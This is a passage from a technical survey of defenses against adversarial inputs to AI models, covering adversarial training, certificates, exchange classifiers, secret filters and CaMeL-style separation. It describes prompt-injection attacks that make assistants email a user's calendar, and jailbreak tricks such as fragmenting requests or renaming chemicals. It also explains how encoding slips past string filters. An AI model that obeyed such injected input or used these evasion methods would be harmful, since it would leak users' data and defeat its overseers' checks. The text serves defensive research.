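Instead of checking each input, a developer can train the model to resist attacks. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the unfinished model and trains it to give the right answer anyway. For universal perturbations of images, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, expressed the goal as

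min over w, max over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ L(w, xᵢ + δ)

where w stands for the network's weights, xᵢ for the training images and δ for one permitted perturbation that all images share. The loss L is high when the network chooses the wrong label.

Solving this directly would take far too long, because it would require searching for a new universal perturbation after every change to the weights. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep one perturbation throughout training. For each small batch of images, they adjust the weights once to lower the loss and the perturbation once to raise it. Training against tailored perturbations can't use this shortcut, because each image needs its own search.

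They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, with changes of at most 8 steps per pixel value. After training, they built new universal perturbations against each finished network, so the attacker had full knowledge of the defended model:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Against tailored perturbations, one-step search | 91.4% | 51.0% |
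| Against tailored perturbations, seven-step search | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Against one shared perturbation | 93.5% | 91.8% |

Training against one shared perturbation gave the best protection and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two percentage points. It took twice as long as ordinary training but needed only about a quarter of the computation of the seven-step method. A faster version, which updates the weights and the perturbation together, added hardly any training time and reached 86.1% accuracy under attack.

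A developer who only has to resist a shared perturbation can also aim to resist larger changes. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Tailored changes of 2 steps per pixel value were often enough to make an ordinary ImageNet classifier much less accurate, and at the time no network could resist tailored changes of 10 steps. Shafahi and colleagues trained an older network, AlexNet, to classify 42.0% of images correctly under a universal attack of 10 steps, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary version. This training lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 56.4% to 49.5%.

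Mummadi and colleagues found that training against tailored perturbations was also surprisingly effective against universal ones, which fits the third row of the table, but it reduced accuracy on unperturbed images more than necessary. They therefore trained with small groups of images sharing a perturbation, which makes the attack at least as strong as using one perturbation for all images. This method lost less accuracy than ordinary adversarial training and also worked for networks that label every region of a street scene.

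The same approach might protect language models against altered images and sounds, whose values can also change by small amounts. A developer could keep one altered clip throughout training and refine it with each batch of conversations. But a classifier can make only a limited number of errors, while an attacker can choose from endless payloads for a language model. A model that had learned to resist a clip carrying a false security warning might still obey one carrying a tool call, so the developer would have to vary the payload during training and test the model on payloads it hadn't seen.

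### What a certificate can prove

Evidence that adversarial training works is only as strong as the attacks used to test it, because a better search may still find a perturbation that succeeds. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted perturbation can do more than a stated amount of damage.

Interval bound propagation is a common way to obtain such a proof. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the possible range of every number in each layer, up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted perturbation can change the label. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which such a proof succeeds.

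*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) adapts the guarantee to a perturbation shared across inputs. The guarantee is the smallest number γ such that no permitted perturbation has more than a γ probability of changing the label of a random input. If γ is 0.2, any one perturbation changes at most 20% of labels, though different perturbations may change the labels of different inputs.

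A simple example shows why this can give a higher guaranteed accuracy than certifying each image separately. Suppose the attacker controls one number u between −1 and 1, and the classifier labels a picture correctly when its score is above zero:

- picture A has the score 0.5 + u
- picture B has the score 0.5 − u

Each score can fall anywhere between −0.5 and 1.5, so neither picture can be certified on its own, and checking them separately gives a guaranteed accuracy of 0%. But the two scores always add up to 1, so they can't both be zero or less for the same u. At least one picture therefore keeps its correct label whatever u the attacker chooses, which raises the guaranteed accuracy to 50%.

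Certifying each picture separately misses this because it treats the u in A and the u in B as unrelated. A certificate against separate changes still holds against a shared one, but a proof that tracks the shared change can guarantee more. The higher figure applies only to a weaker attacker, one who can't tailor the change to each picture.

Interval bounds also lose information inside a single network. Suppose two numbers in a layer both equal u, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. These losses build up from layer to layer. If each of 30 layers doubled the width of the ranges, the final ranges would be about a billion times as wide as the first. Certified training reduces the problem by finding weights that keep the ranges narrow, but this limits what the network can learn.

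The certificates in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* are for networks built from linear layers and an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Extending them to a large language model would be much harder. Attention multiplies numbers that all depend on the attacker's input, and the proof would have to cover every token of the answer. Limits on changes to pixel values or sound samples don't apply to an optimized text trigger, because it isn't a small change to an existing input. A proof would also need a precise description of the conversations it covers, which is difficult for the same reason that measuring success in "every conversation" is difficult.

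### Training models to separate instructions from data

For text, developers have mostly tried to teach models which parts of the input to obey. Typically, they insert an instruction into the data of an ordinary training example and train the model to ignore the insertion and answer the original request. They can also train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's, and the user's over anything in a web page. ASIDE rotates the vectors of data tokens for the same purpose.

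If this training worked perfectly, the model would follow no instruction found in the data, so universal triggers would fail regardless of their wording. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the standard attack text worked far less often on Meta SecAlign than on the ordinary Llama. But the rewriting search succeeded in nearly every scenario on both models, so the training gave almost no protection against an attacker who can search at length.

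The image experiments suggest one possible reason. Networks trained against tailored perturbations from a one-step search got only 51.0% of images right under a universal attack, compared with 86.1% for those trained with a seven-step search. A language model trained on simple inserted instructions may likewise learn to recognize only those. Training on optimized triggers would be closer to universal adversarial training, but updating a text trigger takes far more computation than updating an image.

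That result doesn't show how well Meta SecAlign would resist a universal trigger, because the search tailored its texts to each scenario. A researcher could find out by optimizing one trigger on Meta SecAlign over many tasks and payloads, then trying it once in each of several hundred new contexts. Running the same test on the ordinary version of Llama would show how much the training had reduced the trigger's success.

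## What protection remains once the model has been overridden?

Once an attacker gets past the detectors and the model's training, they control what the model writes, but other software sends the emails, moves the money and displays the answer. A defender can put a check between the model and that software. The check can work even when the attacker fully controls the model, as long as the adversarial input doesn't take over the check too.

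### What the checker receives

Suppose an altered recording has taken over a voice assistant's answer, and the application asks a second model whether to release it. If the second model also receives the recording, an attacker who knows both models can optimize one clip against both, much as Schaeffer and colleagues optimized single images against eight models. If the second model receives only the user's request and the proposed answer, the recording can influence it only through that answer. The attacker then needs a harmful answer that still looks acceptable. But without the recording, the second model can't tell whether a statement about the recording is true.

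This gap affected a test of self-reflection, in which a model judges its own answers. Chen and colleagues asked Voxtral-Mini whether each of its answers fitted the user's instruction or reflected injected commands. Their prompt included the instruction and the answer but not the recording. The check caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers.

The check did better on openly malicious answers, but it caught almost none of the clips that made the model claim to hear nothing or refuse a request. Chen and colleagues explain that such answers only turn down a request and still seem to fit what the user wanted.

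"The audio is empty" is a good reply to a request for a summary if the recording is empty, so even a more capable checker couldn't tell from the request and reply alone whether it was correct. A few lines of code that measure the recording's loudness could, and no adversarial clip can override that measurement. A larger, separate model would probably catch more phishing links than Voxtral-Mini, which has only three billion parameters and was judging its own output.

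### Classifiers that receive the question and the answer

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so even the request is untrusted. A checker can still look for dangerous content, but it may need the request to interpret the answer. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, got around this one by scattering pieces of a harmful request through harmless text or by making the model use innocent names for chemicals. An answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless to a classifier that doesn't have the prompt that set up the code.

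In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It first evaluates the prompt alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier evaluates the answer together with the prompt, in small batches, so it can stop an answer partway through.

This classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the researchers looked for savings. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. For one model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In the final system the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The decision on those exchanges depends on

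0.55 · (probe score) + 0.45 · (classifier score)

The red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
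|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over roughly 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the old system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No attack produced detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the main program did this against the system in the third row, with considerable effort and automated tools.

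Cunningham and colleagues call an attack "universal" if one strategy works on most questions in a subject. The attacker may reword it each time, so these results don't directly measure resistance to a fixed string. The classifier and the probe both depend on the attacker's text, so an attacker with the weights could optimize against them together. Finally, the system is designed to detect knowledge about weapons, which an email sending somebody's calendar to a stranger doesn't contain.

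### A filter for known secrets

Ordinary code can recognize some harmful outputs without any model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an access token, into a chatbot's system prompt. Another language model then wrote ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, keeping the best and rewriting them.

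Security rules in the prompt failed after 49 rounds, markers around the user's text after 84, and rules at both ends of the prompt after 277. A defense counted as failed when the leak score reached 0.9, the score for revealing all three secrets. A filter in the application's code blocked any response containing text from the system prompt, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The filter compares strings of characters, so neither an argument nor an optimized trigger can change its decision about a given response.

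But the task was very narrow. The defender knew exactly which strings to look for, and the researchers measured leaks with nearly the same string comparison that the filter used. If a secret were K7Q2, a response that spelled it "K, 7, Q, 2" would pass the filter and also count as no leak. The attacking model kept the attacks that scored best on this measure, so the search never favored encoded secrets. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that rewording and encoding can get past both the filter and the score. The finding of zero leaks therefore means that no exact copy got out, which the filter nearly guarantees by design.

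Another of their experiments suggests that the secrets were sometimes safe even without the filter. When they combined all the other defenses and removed the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, while a single secret would have scored 0.30.

A filter like this is still worth having for passwords and access keys. But it can't protect information that nobody has listed in advance, which is most of what an assistant reads.

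### Separating the plan from the data

Permission and information-flow designs limit what an output can cause, rather than trying to recognize bad outputs. The best-known example is CaMeL. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits it to Google DeepMind and welcomes it as an exception to years of little progress. CaMeL builds on his 2023 proposal to divide an assistant into two models, one that plans and one that handles untrusted data.

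Consider a user who asks for a summary of a recording. The recording contains a clip that makes a model try to email the user's calendar to a stranger. In an ordinary assistant, a single model receives the request and the recording and has access to the email tool, so the application sends the email. Applied to this case, CaMeL would work as follows:

1. The planning model receives the request and a description of the tools, but not the recording. It writes a short program that opens the recording, asks the other model for a summary and displays the result.
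2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. The other model, which is quarantined, receives the recording, and the clip takes control of it. Instead of a summary, it writes an order to look up the calendar and email it.
4. The interpreter stores that order as the value of a variable called "summary". The quarantined model has no tools, and the program has no step that sends email, so nothing happens to the calendar.
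5. The user sees a strange message where the summary should be.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. Let P(u) be the set of tool-call sequences that the program for request u allows. Then

for every adversarial input x, the calls that the assistant makes belong to P(u)

The statement covers every x, so it holds no matter how many contexts the attacker optimized over. An input that overrides the quarantined model in every conversation still can't add a step to the program.

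If the user asks the assistant to summarize the recording and email the summary to Priya, the program needs an email step that takes the address from the user and the message from the recording. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and the interpreter checks these records against a policy before each tool call. The policy might require that the address come from the user and that Priya be allowed to read everything in the message. If the user had instead asked to send the summary to "whoever requested it in the meeting", the address would come from the recording and violate this policy. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

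The attacker can't choose who receives the email, but could still put a malicious link in the message Priya reads, because the policy doesn't check its content.

The interpreter also has to track indirect influence. Suppose a program sets a reply to "no" and changes it to "yes" if the recording mentions a merger. If the reply stays "no", that value comes from the trusted planner, but it still reveals that the recording didn't mention a merger. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies, so the guarantee is stronger in principle than in the current software.

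### Taking the tool away

A simpler design withdraws the dangerous tools as soon as the assistant opens untrusted data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyzes this design with computer-checked proofs. In one example, close to the case above, an agent summarizes an email containing an instruction to open a web address that includes the user's account number. Opening the email revokes the web tool, so the monitor that checks every call denies the request.

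Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if the following holds for any two possible values s and s′ of the user's private data:

if an injection lets the attacker tell s from s′, the attacker could also tell them apart by dealing with the reference agent

This definition allows for disclosures the user wanted. If the agent sends the user's free hours to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains the same hours reveals nothing new.

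He proves that the agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted data. The proof assumes that each injection is a single tool call and that the secrets don't affect when the model follows it. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to an injection that deletes files without revealing anything.

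The agent has to give up the tools before it reads the untrusted text. If it reads the text, looks up a secret, and only then gives up the email tool, an injection can make it email the secret while it still has the tool. This design doesn't work for a user who wants the summary emailed to Priya, because the agent no longer has the email tool when it writes the summary. As Dongol points out, a monitor that denies every call also meets the definition, so a developer has to measure usefulness separately.

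### What the separation costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests showed larger losses in performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that one agent delegates work to several specialists, and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately.

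The remaining attacks all succeeded because the main agent copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions for a specialist, and the specialist's planner treated the text as a request from its user. The researchers then made the interpreter send such text through a separate channel that planners can't read, and attack success fell to 0.0%. These were the benchmark's own attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where the separation can break than about how much it would reduce the success of stronger attacks.

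On another benchmark, which consists of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. The separate channel lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planner had to write the whole program before seeing any data, so the program couldn't add a step when a tool's reply showed that the task needed one.

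Stricter control of data makes an agent less useful. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that pays an invoice. A fixed plan can be what the user wanted and still send the money to an attacker, because the account number comes from the invoice. Their system labels each value by how far it can be trusted and rejects plans in which less trusted data determines a more sensitive action. It keeps the labels when it stores a result for a later request. With these checks, one standard attack on AgentDojo never succeeded, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Many legitimate tasks, such as paying an invoice, require acting on outside information.

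Planning is even harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with four in AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the system completed 62 of 109 tasks (57%) when it had five attempts at each, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

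### Asking the user

Requiring the user to confirm an action lets an assistant keep a tool it would otherwise have to lose. Voxtral-Mini's tendency to request confirmation is largely why the calendar attack by Chen and colleagues succeeded only 59% of the time on it, compared with 83% and 95% on the other two models that could use tools. No real users took part, so the test doesn't show how many would have refused. An attacker could also try to optimize a clip that suppresses these requests, because they come from the model under attack. If the application requests confirmation instead and displays the actual recipient and message, the model can't skip that step or misdescribe the email.

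Protection also depends on exactly what the user approves. Dongol describes an agent that needs permission for each email. If the user's approval covers the next use of the email tool, an injected call can use up that approval by sending private data before the agent sends the intended reply. If the approval covers only the exact message, the monitor denies the injected call unless its text is identical. An attacker who can time the messages still learns a little, because when the private data matches the approved reply, the injected call goes through and the reply arrives one step early.

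Asking the user to approve the exact action works for an occasional payment or email, but a user who has to approve dozens of actions a day may well stop reading the requests.

### False answers that break no rule

None of these controls ensures that the model's answer is true. Suppose the clip makes the quarantined model report that a meeting approved a budget it actually rejected. The program requests a summary and displays it, so every step is allowed. The interpreter labels the text as coming from an untrusted recording, but it would give an accurate summary the same label. If the user then moves money because of the summary, the order comes from the user and passes every check.

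Some attacks can do harm without using a tool. Visual Memory Injection, for example, puts a stock tip or a voting recommendation in an ordinary-looking answer. A policy could forbid the assistant from giving any financial advice, but it can't tell whether a recommendation is slanted or honest by where its words came from.

A false answer can also affect which actions an approved program takes. In Foerster and colleagues' system, a quarantined model describes what is on the screen, and the program uses that description to choose a branch. The researchers carried out two attacks that stayed within the approved plan. In one, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. In the other, they altered an advertisement's pixels so that the model gave the advertisement's location when the program requested something else.

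The researchers tried to catch these errors by comparing the model's report with the page's underlying code and by asking a different model to check it. The altered pixels got past both checks because the screenshot, the code and the report all looked legitimate. Adding the second model raised total token use to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent.

Users can compare a summary with its source. An application could show a transcript from a separate speech recognizer next to the summary, although the same clip might affect both the model and the recognizer if they share an encoder. A recommendation is harder to check, because several phones or stocks may be reasonable choices and the attacker only needs the model to recommend a particular one.
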